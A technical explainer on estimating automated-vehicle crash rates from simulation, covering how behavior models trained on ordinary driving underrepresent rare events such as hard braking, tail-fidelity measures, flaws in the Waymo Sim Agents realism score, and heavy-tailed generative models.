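# Rare behavior in data-driven models of people and traffic, and the estimation of crash rates from near misses

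## What a failure-rate estimate needs from a model of human behavior

The failure rate of an automated vehicle is the expected number of failures, such as crashes, per mile, hour or trip. Developers and regulators want to know this rate before the vehicle goes into wide use, when it has driven too little for them to measure the rate by counting crashes. They therefore estimate it, often in simulation. The simulation combines the automated system, here called the agent under test, with a behavior model, a probability model of how the people and objects around the agent act. Researchers usually fit the behavior model to ordinary data, meaning recordings of everyday driving in which crashes and close calls are very rare or absent. But many of the failures that matter follow from rare behavior, such as a driver ahead braking as hard as the tires allow.

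### A car behind a driver who may brake

Suppose an automated car follows a human-driven car at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), two seconds behind. Most of the time the driver ahead speeds up and slows down a little, and the automated car copes. Once in a long while the driver brakes hard, and then the outcome depends on the gap, the speeds and the automated car's controls. The failure rate is a sum over everything the driver ahead might do:

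R = Σ f(b) × q(b)

Here f(b) is how often behavior b occurs, say per million miles, and q(b) is the chance that the agent fails when it meets b. In an invented example, drivers ahead brake gently 500,000 times per million miles, firmly 2,000 times and at the limit of their tires 20 times. The automated car crashes in none of the gentle cases, one in 100,000 of the firm ones and one in 20 of the hardest. The sum is 0 + 0.02 + 1, or 1.02 crashes per million miles, and the 20 hardest braking events, out of about half a million, account for 98% of it.

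The two factors come from different places. Running the agent in the simulator gives q(b). The behavior model gives f(b), and no amount of testing of the agent will correct it. (In dense traffic the other drivers also react to the agent, so b has to stand for a way of reacting and not for a fixed maneuver. The sum keeps its form.)

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, worked through this very case. They extracted 163,332 stretches of car-following from recordings made around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and fitted a simple rule to the car in front. Its acceleration 0.3 seconds from now is 0.85 times its present acceleration, plus a small correction for speed, plus a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.39 m/s². A behavior is then a whole sequence of draws lasting up to 36 seconds, and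 the sum becomes an integral:

P(crash) = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

where f(x) is the probability density of the sequence x, and I(x) is 1 if the automated car hits the car in front and 0 if it does not.

### What faster sampling buys

The direct way to evaluate such an integral is to draw sequences from the model and count crashes, but this is slow. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the usual rule that estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε takes on the order of 1/(pε²) runs. Zhao and colleagues needed 430 million runs to estimate their crash rate to within 20% at 80% confidence, which implies roughly one crash in ten million runs.

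Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. The simulator draws from an altered density f*(x), under which the car in front accelerates and brakes much harder, so that crashes are common. Each crash is then weighted by f(x)/f*(x), where f is the model's original density. If the alteration made a sequence a thousand times more likely, a crash in that sequence counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this method, 3,840 runs gave the same precision as 430 million without it, and the two estimates converged. Zhao and colleagues take the agreement to show that the method is unbiased, which it does with respect to the model. But both estimates depend on f, so if f gives hard braking a tenth of its real frequency, both methods approach the same wrong number.

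The fitted parameters show how far off f might be. The acceleration of the car in front has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² is about eight standard deviations from the mean, and the model gives it a probability of roughly one in a quadrillion at any given moment. Real drivers occasionally brake that hard. Almost none of the crashes in the 430 million runs can have involved such braking, so the estimate applies to an automated car following a driver who hardly ever makes an emergency stop.

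A failure-rate estimate still depends on the model of human behavior when that model is more flexible. O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on a California highway, and their search method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. They state that the resulting probability is "only meaningful insofar as" the distribution of road conditions and driver behavior can be estimated. They set part of that distribution by hand, starting every car in the simulation at between 10 and 20 m/s. As they point out, the search still finds dangerous scenarios when the model is inaccurate. That may be enough for an engineer looking for faults to repair, but a failure rate also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs.

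### How rarely crashes appear in recorded driving

The obvious remedy is to learn f(b) for rare behavior from more data. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses a rate of about one crash per million miles for human drivers. This is right only as an order of magnitude, because the rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or about 1.9 per million miles. The rate for a single vehicle is higher because most crashes involve more than one, and the National Safety Council, a US nonprofit, estimates that including unreported crashes would more than double it. Minor contacts are even more common. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated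 Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that counted crashes of every kind.

| What counts as an event | Miles per event | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle's involvement in a fatal crash | 59 million | National Safety Council |
| A police-reported crash | 533,000 | NHTSA |
| One vehicle's involvement in a police-reported crash | 301,000 | National Safety Council |
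| One vehicle's involvement in any crash, reported or not | 141,000 | National Safety Council |
| Ride-hail crash with an impact at 5 mph or more | 85,027 | *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* |
| Ride-hail crash of any kind | 15,414 | *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* |

A data set of 5,000 miles has a 99.5% chance of containing no crashes if they happen once per million miles, and still a more than 96% chance if they happen once per 141,000 miles. Very large data sets do contain some crashes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Unseen* that SHRP 2, a large US study of volunteers' everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. The recordings behind Zhao and colleagues' model cover 1.3 million miles, enough for perhaps four police-reported crashes, but the researchers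 kept only stretches of more than 50 seconds in which nobody changed lanes or cut in. That filter may well discard the moments when driving becomes dangerous.

A record with no events still puts an upper bound on the event's probability. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would have left the record empty less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on p. This is known as the "rule of three". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to statistical papers of the early 1980s and call it very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet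 occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication.

If each mile is treated as a trial, the bound after one million miles without a crash is three crashes per million miles, or one per 333,000. The average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash every 301,000 miles, so a million miles without a crash is barely enough to show that the automated car does better than average. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation by Smith at that confidence level: 725,000 miles without incident to show fewer crashes than human drivers have, and 300 million to show fewer fatal ones. Åsljung (2022) states in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that showing an accident rate below one per million hours takes three million hours of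 driving without an accident.

One company, Waymo, now has mileage on this scale. Its robotaxis have covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. An independent study, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million of those miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is some 64 crashes, which is plenty for a direct comparison. Fatal crashes are too rare for this, since average human drivers would be in only four or five of them over the full 271 million miles. Crashes can also be counted only after the miles have been driven, so the count cannot be used to approve a vehicle's first release. Strictly, it applies only to the software and cities that produced it, because the rule of three and related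 methods assume that every mile carries the same risk.

The rule also applies to behavior. If 5,000 miles of recordings contain no emergency stop by a driver ahead, then f(b) for emergency stops could be anything from zero to 600 per million miles. In the invented example above, where the automated car crashes in one of every 20 such stops, the crash rate could then be anything from zero to 30 per million miles. A behavior model fitted to those recordings will still give a definite rate of emergency stops, but that rate comes from the mathematical form that the modeler chose.

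### Tails and near misses

The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme values. If 1% of braking events are harder than 3 m/s², that 1% can be treated as the tail. The frequency of even harder braking depends on how fast the probability falls as braking gets harder. A distribution is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential curve. In all three distributions below, 1% of braking events exceed 3 m/s², but the probability of much harder braking differs between them.

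| Shape of the tail | Harder than 3 m/s² | Harder than 6 m/s² | Harder than 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 670 billion |
| Exponential (the borderline) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Power law with exponent 3 (heavy) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 2,700 |

A few hundred recorded events are too few to distinguish the three. At 6 m/s², the heaviest and lightest tails differ by a factor of more than 700. Tire grip stops any ordinary car from braking much harder than 10 m/s², so the real tail ends, but the difference matters well below that limit.

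A model must also reproduce how often cars come close to each other. Yan and colleagues describe a roundabout where one car circulates while another is about to enter. If small gaps between the two are rarer in the simulation than in real traffic, the simulation has too few crashes and the automated car looks safer than it is. The error can also go the other way. The network that Yan and colleagues trained, mostly on normal driving, produced unrealistically many crashes until they added a correction. Tail fidelity is how closely a model matches the real frequency and form of rare behavior, and it needs its own measures.

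Near misses are events that came close to a crash by a stated measure and threshold. The most familiar measure is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. A car that is 15 meters behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 1.5 seconds. "Present motion" can mean present speed or present acceleration. In the example at the start of this section, both cars travel at 20 m/s with 40 meters between them. At the instant the driver ahead starts braking at 6 m/s², the speeds are still equal, so a TTC based on speed alone is infinite. A TTC that includes the braking, as Åsljung defines the measure, is about 3.7 seconds.

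Post-encroachment time (PET), which suits crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears the middle of a junction and a car reaches the same point 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET is calculated from two observed times, so it requires no prediction. With both PET and time to collision (TTC), someone has to choose the threshold below which an encounter counts as a near miss. An encounter whose smallest TTC was 1.2 seconds is a near miss at a threshold of 1.5 seconds but not at 1 second. Li and colleagues remark that countless encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, so a count of near misses can't be used directly as a crash rate.

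Researchers have tried to estimate the missing probability in two ways. The first is to build a behavior model that generates rare behavior at its real frequency, so that summing over behaviors gives the correct probability. The second does not use f(b) or q(b). Researchers record how close the agent came to crashing in many encounters, then extrapolate from the near misses to crashes using extreme value theory, the statistics of events more extreme than any observed. Åsljung uses both in his thesis, with a guided search in simulation and an extrapolation from driving on real roads. He writes that simulation needs validated models of the system and its surroundings. Extrapolation does not need the model of the surroundings, but Li and colleagues think it relies on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are hard to verify.

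## What tail fidelity means and how to measure it

To measure tail fidelity, someone first has to choose a quantity s that says how extreme a piece of behavior is, such as the hardest braking in an encounter. For a threshold u, the tail ratio is then

T(u) = P_real(s > u) / P_model(s > u)

Both probabilities must refer to the same unit of exposure (a moment, an encounter, a mile) and the same kind of road. A ratio of 100 means that real people exceed the threshold 100 times as often as simulated ones. A model has tail fidelity to within a factor c, up to a level u*, if T(u) lies between 1/c and c for every threshold in the tail up to u*, and if the behavior beyond the threshold takes the same forms in the same proportions as in real traffic. Without the second condition, a model could meet the definition with the right number of emergency stops even if they all happened on empty roads. The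 definition includes the limit u* because no data set can support the claim for every threshold.

### From a single action to a crash

The simplest tail is that of one action at one moment. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a car's next acceleration from its recent past. They divide the difference between the actual and predicted acceleration by the predicted standard deviation, then fit a heavy-tailed distribution to this residual instead of a normal one. Under the fitted distribution, the chance of exceeding x in either direction is (1 + x/a)^(1/k), where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, sets how heavy the tail is.

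A model can match how often a behavior occurs at single moments and still produce unrealistic trajectories. Suppose a driver brakes at 6 m/s² or harder in one out of every 10,000 moments, each a tenth of a second long. A simulator that drew each moment independently could match that frequency exactly, but its hard braking would almost always last only a tenth of a second and take at least 0.6 m/s off the car's speed. Two seconds of hard braking, which takes off at least 12 m/s, would need 20 such draws in a row, with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. Real drivers who brake hard tend to keep braking. Learned simulators make each step depend on earlier ones, so they can produce a sustained stop, but checking single moments can't show whether they do so often enough.

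A model can have each driver's tail exactly right and still get the joint tail wrong, which is how often several people's rare behaviors coincide. Suppose a driver stops suddenly in one encounter out of 1,000, and the driver behind is slow to notice in one out of 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. If a common cause such as glare from low sun makes the driver behind slow to notice in half of the encounters where the first stops suddenly, they coincide once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) assumes, to keep simulation fast, that road users choose their next moves independently given the map and the scene so far. This allows for common causes that the recording contains and for reactions that build up over several steps, but not for unrecorded causes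 such as glare.

Finally, tail fidelity can refer to outcomes, meaning how often crashes happen, of what types, and how severe they are. This tail is the easiest to check because national statistics exist for it, but two errors can cancel out. Simulated drivers who brake hard too rarely and react too slowly may still hit each other at the right rate. If an automated car with fast reactions replaces one of them, slow reactions no longer offset the shortage of hard braking around it, so its simulated crash rate is too low.

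### Plausible crashes and varied crashes

Researchers also judge simulated traffic by whether single scenes look real and whether the scenes cover a wide range. In a master's thesis, Fauth (2025), in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, adapts two measures of this kind from image generation. Precision is the chance that a generated sample falls inside the range of things that really occur, and recall is the chance that a real sample falls inside the range of things that the model generates. (Fauth calls the first kind of measure "fidelity", a different use of the word from the one here.)

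Both measures depend only on whether samples fall within a range, not on how often they occur. A simulator in which one encounter in a hundred ends in a crash could score perfectly on both even if the real rate is one in a million, provided that every simulated crash looks real and every real type of crash appears. In practice the range has to be estimated from samples, commonly by drawing a sphere around each sample that reaches its k-th nearest neighbor. Samples in the tail are far apart, so their spheres are wide and an unrealistic crash can easily fall inside one.

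### Why an average over all behavior misses the tail

The usual measure of how far a model distribution M lies from the real distribution P is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/M) over what really happens. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 1 in a million and the model gives it 1 in 100 million. Counting only whether the event happens, the divergence is

10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × ln((1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0000046 − 0.0000010

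or about 0.000004 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If every failure follows from that event, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of 100. A model that gives 50.13% to something that really happens half the time has about the same divergence, and that error would hardly matter to anyone.

Log-likelihood, which many learned models are trained to maximize, has the same weakness. A model's average log-likelihood on real data is a constant minus this divergence, so correcting the hundredfold error would raise that average by only 0.000004 per trial.

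### The Sim Agents realism score

A widely used score for simulated traffic comes from a public contest that Waymo started in 2023. In the task that *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and a map, then simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning that each road user reacts to the others and the model's outputs become its next inputs. Each scene has only one real continuation, as Waymo's contest web page, *Sim Agents*, points out, so the score measures how probable that continuation is under the 32 simulated ones.

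For a feature such as speed, the scorer pools a road user's values from all 32 runs and all 80 steps, 2,560 in total, into a histogram. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bins as 20. At each step, the scorer finds the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares. A weighted average over features, and then over scenes, gives the total. The 2025 weights, listed in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), include 25% for collisions, 25% for leaving the road and 10% for time-to-collision (TTC).

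The time-to-collision (TTC) term uses the same kind of histogram. Montali and colleagues defined TTC as the time until a road user would hit the one it is following if both kept their speeds constant, so it was undefined for crossing or head-on encounters. Since 2025 it has been computed only for vehicles. The collision term depends only on whether a road user touched another at any point in the eight seconds, so its histogram has 32 yes-or-no values in two bins.

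Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to the count in each bin so that empty bins don't get a probability of zero. With two bins and 32 runs, a collision that never occurred in the simulation gets a probability of 0.1/32.2, or about 1 in 320. (The constant for collisions is probably smaller, because they report a collision score of 1.000 for replayed recordings, where 0.1 would give 0.997.) Whatever its value, the constant determines the estimate when no run has a collision, so the estimate is the same whether the model's actual collision probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million.

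The collision term has a more serious problem. Take a scene with one scored road user, who collides with true probability p and, in the simulation, with probability m. The term equals the simulated share of whatever really happened. Leaving the smoothing aside, its average is

(1 − p)(1 − m) + pm = 1 − p − m + 2pm

For any p below one half, this is highest when m is zero. The algebra is more complicated with more road users in the scene, but with only 32 runs the same holds for collisions that the model can't predict from the scene and that are rarer than about one in a thousand. A model that never simulates these collisions then scores better than one that simulates them at the true rate. Consistent with this, *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that the collision score usually rises as the simulated collision rate falls. Several teams in the 2023 contest added steps to avoid or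 discard collisions, which Montali and colleagues say could be seen as "trimming the tail of the distribution".

If the event in the divergence example is a collision, the model with the correct probability would score about 0.00000025 lower than the model that is wrong by a factor of 100. The gap between the two best totals in Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, 0.7867 and 0.7861, is about 2,400 times as large. There are also too few recorded scenes to help. The 44,520 test scenes total 99 hours of traffic, and an event with a probability of one in a million per scene has a 96% chance of appearing in none of them.

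Most of the collisions in the recordings are probably not real. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, sampled 5,000 training scenes and found collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories, almost certainly from labeling errors. When she copied the recorded trajectories exactly but set every collision and off-road flag to zero, the total score was only 0.72, well below that of an exact copy with the errors left in. In another test, clean recordings scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs cut the total to 0.57, while adding a collision at every step of a single run barely changed it. The score is therefore almost unaffected by how severe or prolonged a collision is. Because it pools time steps, it also doesn't distinguish a two-second emergency stop from twenty separate jabs at the brake.

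The total score is somewhat informative about ordinary driving. In PufferDrive's reimplementation, *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, replayed human driving scores about 0.83, a good learned model about 0.80 and random motion about 0.49. But simulators with similar totals can have different collision rates. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three simulators with totals of 0.763, 0.765 and 0.761 and collision rates of 5.5%, 4.7% and 4.2% respectively, all far above those of real traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues, who trained a model directly on the score, caution that defects in the score may partly explain why results have leveled off.

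Montali and colleagues suggest adding more close calls and collisions to the test data. This would help in checking what form rare behavior takes, but not how often it occurs, unless someone also recorded how much ordinary driving the added events came from.

### Measures aimed at the tail

The tail ratio is the most direct measure of tail fidelity. Chen and colleagues compute it at five predicted standard deviations and find an average of about 71,000 for the normal distribution and 0.88 for their power law. That is an 80,000-fold change, yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls only by about half, from 0.423 to 0.198.

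However, the ratio of 71,000 overstates the effect of the tail's shape. A standard normal distribution puts one value in 1.7 million beyond five standard deviations, so a ratio of 71,000 implies that about 4% of real values lie there. By Chebyshev's inequality, 4% is the most that any distribution can have beyond five of its own standard deviations. The network must therefore have predicted standard deviations that were too small in some of the data sets. For one of them, MicroSimACC, the fitted power law puts 21% of values beyond five predicted standard deviations. A normal distribution with a larger spread would remove part of the discrepancy. Also, a threshold that 4% of values exceed is not very far into the tail. A threshold in physical units, such as 6 m/s², avoids the first problem because it does not depend on the predicted standard deviation. Reporting ratios at several thresholds,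 separately for each data set, reveals errors that would cancel in an average.

A return-level plot covers all thresholds at once. The return level for a period of N events is the value that one event in N exceeds on average. In a record of N braking events, the hardest has an estimated return period of N, the second hardest N/2, and so on. Plotting these values against the logarithm of the period, with the model's curve on the same axes, shows where the model departs from the record. In all three example tails from the previous section, one braking event in 100 exceeds 3 m/s², but the levels for a period of 1,000 are 4.0 m/s² (normal), 4.5 (exponential) and 6.5 (power law). The horizontal distance between the recorded and simulated curves gives the tail ratio at that level. The far end of the recorded curve is unreliable, because the true return period of the hardest event in the record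 could be anything from about N/4 to 40N. Extreme value theory provides methods for extending the curve past that point.

Researchers can also compare near misses and crashes in recorded and simulated data. For near misses, they find the smallest TTC or post-encroachment time in each encounter, then compare how often it falls below 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds in the two datasets. A standard test on the whole distribution is not sensitive enough to the tail. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If the real tail holds a millionth of the probability and the model's tail holds no more than that, the gap in the tail can't exceed a millionth. For crashes, researchers compare rates, types and impact speeds. Police records cover many real crashes but seldom include the trajectories that led to them.

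How much real data each measure needs depends on the number of independent events in the tail. With n such events, the relative standard error of the observed rate is about 1/√n. Twenty consecutive readings from one emergency stop count as one event.

| Measure | Purpose | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tail ratio for an event of probability p | Exposing a hundredfold underestimate | About 3/p trials |
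| Tail ratio for an event of probability p | Estimating the ratio to within a factor of two | About 8/p trials |
| Tail ratio for an event of probability p | Estimating the ratio to within 20% | About 100/p trials |
| Return-level plot | Checking the curve to within a factor of two, up to a period of N | About 10N trials |
| Near-miss distribution | Comparing rates to within 20% | About 100 near misses in each TTC or PET band |
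| Crash distribution | Measuring a crash type's 10% share to within 3 percentage points | About 400 crashes |

Estimating the tail ratio for a one-in-a-million event therefore takes 3 million to 100 million recorded trials. The estimate also requires simulated events. At the real-world rate of one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles, producing 400 simulated crashes takes about 213 million simulated miles, unless importance sampling reduces the number.

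These figures assume that the recorded and simulated traffic come from comparable situations. Xiao and colleagues point out that comparing a fast scene with a pooled data set of mostly slow traffic is misleading, so they compare each simulated segment with the most similar recorded ones. This works well enough for ordinary behavior, but each comparison then uses only a few recordings, which are even less likely to include the rare event.

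## Why models trained on ordinary behavior get rare behavior wrong

Most behavior models learn by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded behavior as probable as possible. Each recorded moment counts once, so common behavior dominates the fit. Suppose a driver's acceleration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s² in 999 moments out of 1,000, and a standard deviation of 4 m/s² in the remaining one, when something has gone wrong. A single normal distribution fitted to these data has a variance of 0.999 × 0.49 + 0.001 × 16 ≈ 0.506, or a standard deviation of 0.711 m/s². The abnormal moments are 0.1% of the data and contribute 3% of the variance, but they raise the standard deviation by only 0.011 m/s². Drivers in this example brake harder than 6 m/s² in about one moment out of 15,000. Under the fitted model, such braking is about four trillion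 times rarer.

Recording a thousand times as much driving would leave the fitted value at 0.711, because no normal distribution has the right shape. A mixture of two normal distributions could match these data, but its tail would then depend on very few events. About ten of 10,000 recorded moments are abnormal, and ten values determine a standard deviation only to within about 22%. Either 3.1 or 4.9 m/s² would therefore be a plausible estimate, yet the two give probabilities of braking harder than 9 m/s² that differ by a factor of more than 15. For braking harder than any recorded event, the probability comes only from the assumed mathematical form.

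Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022), in *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, point out that fitting one model to all the data gives a biased estimate of how heavy the tail is. They trained several generative models on synthetic data with eight variables, one of them heavy-tailed. A standard model had a test loss of 10.25, and one with a corrected tail had 10.11. They also compared the heavy-tailed variable's average value beyond a high quantile in the real and generated data. The standard model was off by 29.6 and the corrected one by 2.9. A developer choosing between them by test loss would have had little reason to prefer the corrected model.

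### Limits set by the form of the output

A network that predicts a new mean and standard deviation at every moment is more flexible than a single normal distribution, because narrow and wide normal distributions pooled over many moments can add up to a heavy tail. But this works only if the network predicts a large standard deviation before an emergency stop begins. If the recorded scene contains no warning, the network predicts a small one, and the stop lies many standard deviations from the predicted mean. Chen and colleagues' shifted power law is one way to reduce this limitation.

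Many recent traffic simulators are designed like language models. At each step, the network chooses a road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens, which developers usually build by grouping similar recorded movements. The network can give each token any probability, so the probability doesn't have to fall along a preset curve as braking gets harder. But a movement that is missing from the vocabulary can't occur. Suppose each token covers half a second. Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 6 changes the car's position over that time by only 25 cm, so a coarse vocabulary may have one token for both. If that token stands for 6 m/s², a simulated driver going at 20 m/s needs at least 33 meters to stop, while a real one might need only 25, so an automated car following behind has 8 more meters to stop in the simulation than it would in reality.

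The rule for drawing tokens can remove rare behavior even when the network has learned it correctly. Under one common rule, the simulator keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and discards the rest. A sudden stop with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then never happens. Another common adjustment, sampling at a low "temperature", raises each probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results. If one token has nearly all the probability, a power of 1.25 reduces a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Both rules mostly affect behavior that nothing in the scene prompts. Hard braking stays in the simulation as a probable response to the car in front braking hard, but few simulated drivers brake hard first.

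### Why smooth maps of normal noise have light tails

Other generative models draw random noise, usually from a standard normal distribution, and pass it through a network that turns it into a sample, such as a trajectory. In a normalizing flow, the network is an invertible map, so one can calculate the exact probability density of any sample. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved that many such maps cannot produce a heavy tail.

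The proof concerns Lipschitz maps, whose slope never exceeds some limit L: moving the noise by a given distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions have this property. A quantity X is light-tailed if the average of exp(λ|X|) is finite for some positive λ. Let the noise Z be light-tailed and let T be a map with slope limit L. Then

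|T(Z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|Z|

Multiplying both sides by λ/L, exponentiating and taking the average (written E) gives

E exp((λ/L)|T(Z)|) ≤ exp(λ|T(0)|/L) × E exp(λ|Z|)

For a suitable λ the right side is finite, so the left side is finite too, and T(Z) is light-tailed.

If the slope is at most 3, the output can differ from T(0) by more than 15 only when the noise is more than 5 from zero. For one standard normal value, the probability of that is at most 6 in 10 million. For any number of noise values, a standard result on normal noise shows that an output with slope at most 3 exceeds its mean by 15 with a probability of at most exp(−15²/(2 × 3²)), or about 4 in a million.

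Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, gives a value more than 15 from zero about once in 230 draws. An increasing function that turns standard normal noise into this distribution has to map 2.85 to 15 and 4.89 to about 1,000. Its average slope is about 5 between zero and the first point and about 200 between zero and the second, and it keeps growing farther out.

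Jaini and colleagues tested this by training flows on 10,000 samples from a two-variable version of that distribution. They measured the weight of the tail by a coefficient whose exact value is 0 for normal noise and 0.5 for the target. Their estimates were rough, at 0.15 for the noise and 0.81 for the target. Real-NVP, a popular flow, had an estimated coefficient of 0.15, the same as the noise, whether it had two, three or five blocks of layers. But its average log-likelihood on test data was within 0.13 of the true distribution's. Some flows are exempt from the theorem in theory because they multiply the noise by an exponential function, which has no slope limit. Jaini and colleagues found that this made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, and that the bounded functions usually substituted for it restore the limit.

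### Repairs for the light tail

A generative model can produce a heavy tail either by starting from heavy-tailed noise or by transforming the noise with a map whose slope is unbounded. Jaini and colleagues' tail-adaptive flow uses noise from a Student's t distribution, with the degrees of freedom learned during training. In their experiment, its tail coefficient was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the target.

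However, the repair makes every output heavy-tailed, which is wrong if a driver's braking has a heavy tail and the car's position in its lane does not. Laszkiewicz and colleagues therefore estimate the tail of each variable from its largest values, give light-tailed variables normal noise and heavy-tailed ones Student's t noise, and restrict how the layers combine the two groups. The restriction is necessary because mixing can give a light-tailed variable a heavy tail. Han, Hwang and Chang (2025), in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference*, prove that when a Lipschitz layer mixes variables with different power-law tails, the output takes on the heaviest tail among the inputs that influence it at large values. Without the restriction, a traffic model could produce realistic emergency braking but far too many cars swerving out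 of their lanes.

Networks also train badly on heavy-tailed inputs. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, trained small networks to predict a quantity equal to one of 100 inputs plus normal noise with a variance of 1, so the lowest achievable squared error was 1. With nearly normal inputs, two types of network had median errors of 1.02 and 1.15. With inputs from a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, their median errors were about 102,000 and 336 respectively. Hickling and Prangle therefore keep normal noise and create the tail in a last layer. For a positive noise value z, the layer computes

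R(z) = μ + (σ/λ) × (p(z)^(−λ) − 1)

and it treats negative values as a mirror image. Here p(z) is the probability that a standard normal value lies farther from zero than z, μ and σ set the location and scale, and λ sets the weight of the tail. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a noise value of 2 becomes 7.4 and a noise value of 5 becomes about 2,600.

On synthetic data with 50 variables and very heavy tails, the last-layer method had a test loss of 2.54 per variable, against 2.62 for the best method with heavy-tailed noise. Flows that started from normal noise, or from a mixture of five normal distributions, failed to converge in at least one of ten attempts. When the tails were nearly normal, all the methods did about equally well. On daily stock returns, the last-layer method was again ahead, but only slightly.

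Work from 2026 extends these ideas to flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise step by step to data. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) replaces each heavy-tailed value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, trains an ordinary model on the result and reverses the transformation after sampling. A value of 1,000 becomes 6.9 during training, and a power-law tail becomes an exponential one, which counts as light. The slope of a map from normal noise to an exponential tail must still grow without limit, but only roughly in proportion to the noise value, far more slowly than for a power law. Pachebat compared five methods on 144 kinds of synthetic data. For the heaviest tails, between 2% and 14% of runs with the logarithm failed badly, depending on the number of variables, compared with 32% to 58% for two versions of Hickling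 and Prangle's method. The logarithm method still typically missed the average of the most extreme 1% of values by 20% to 27%, and a one-in-a-million event is much farther out in the tail. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) instead proposes heavy-tailed noise for flow matching.

Diffusion models, also called score-based models, add noise to data in many small steps and train a network to remove it. To generate a sample, they start from normal noise and run the steps in reverse. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) shows that heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of added noise, so a normal starting distribution has too little probability in the tail. Fassina and colleagues train a normalizing flow to supply the starting points and use the diffusion model to refine them.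 In a two-variable test, this method came much closer than standard diffusion to the real quantiles, up to the level that one value in 10,000 exceeds. But the flow in that test used Student's t noise with exactly the target's degrees of freedom, a number that someone modeling real drivers would have to estimate from a few extreme events.

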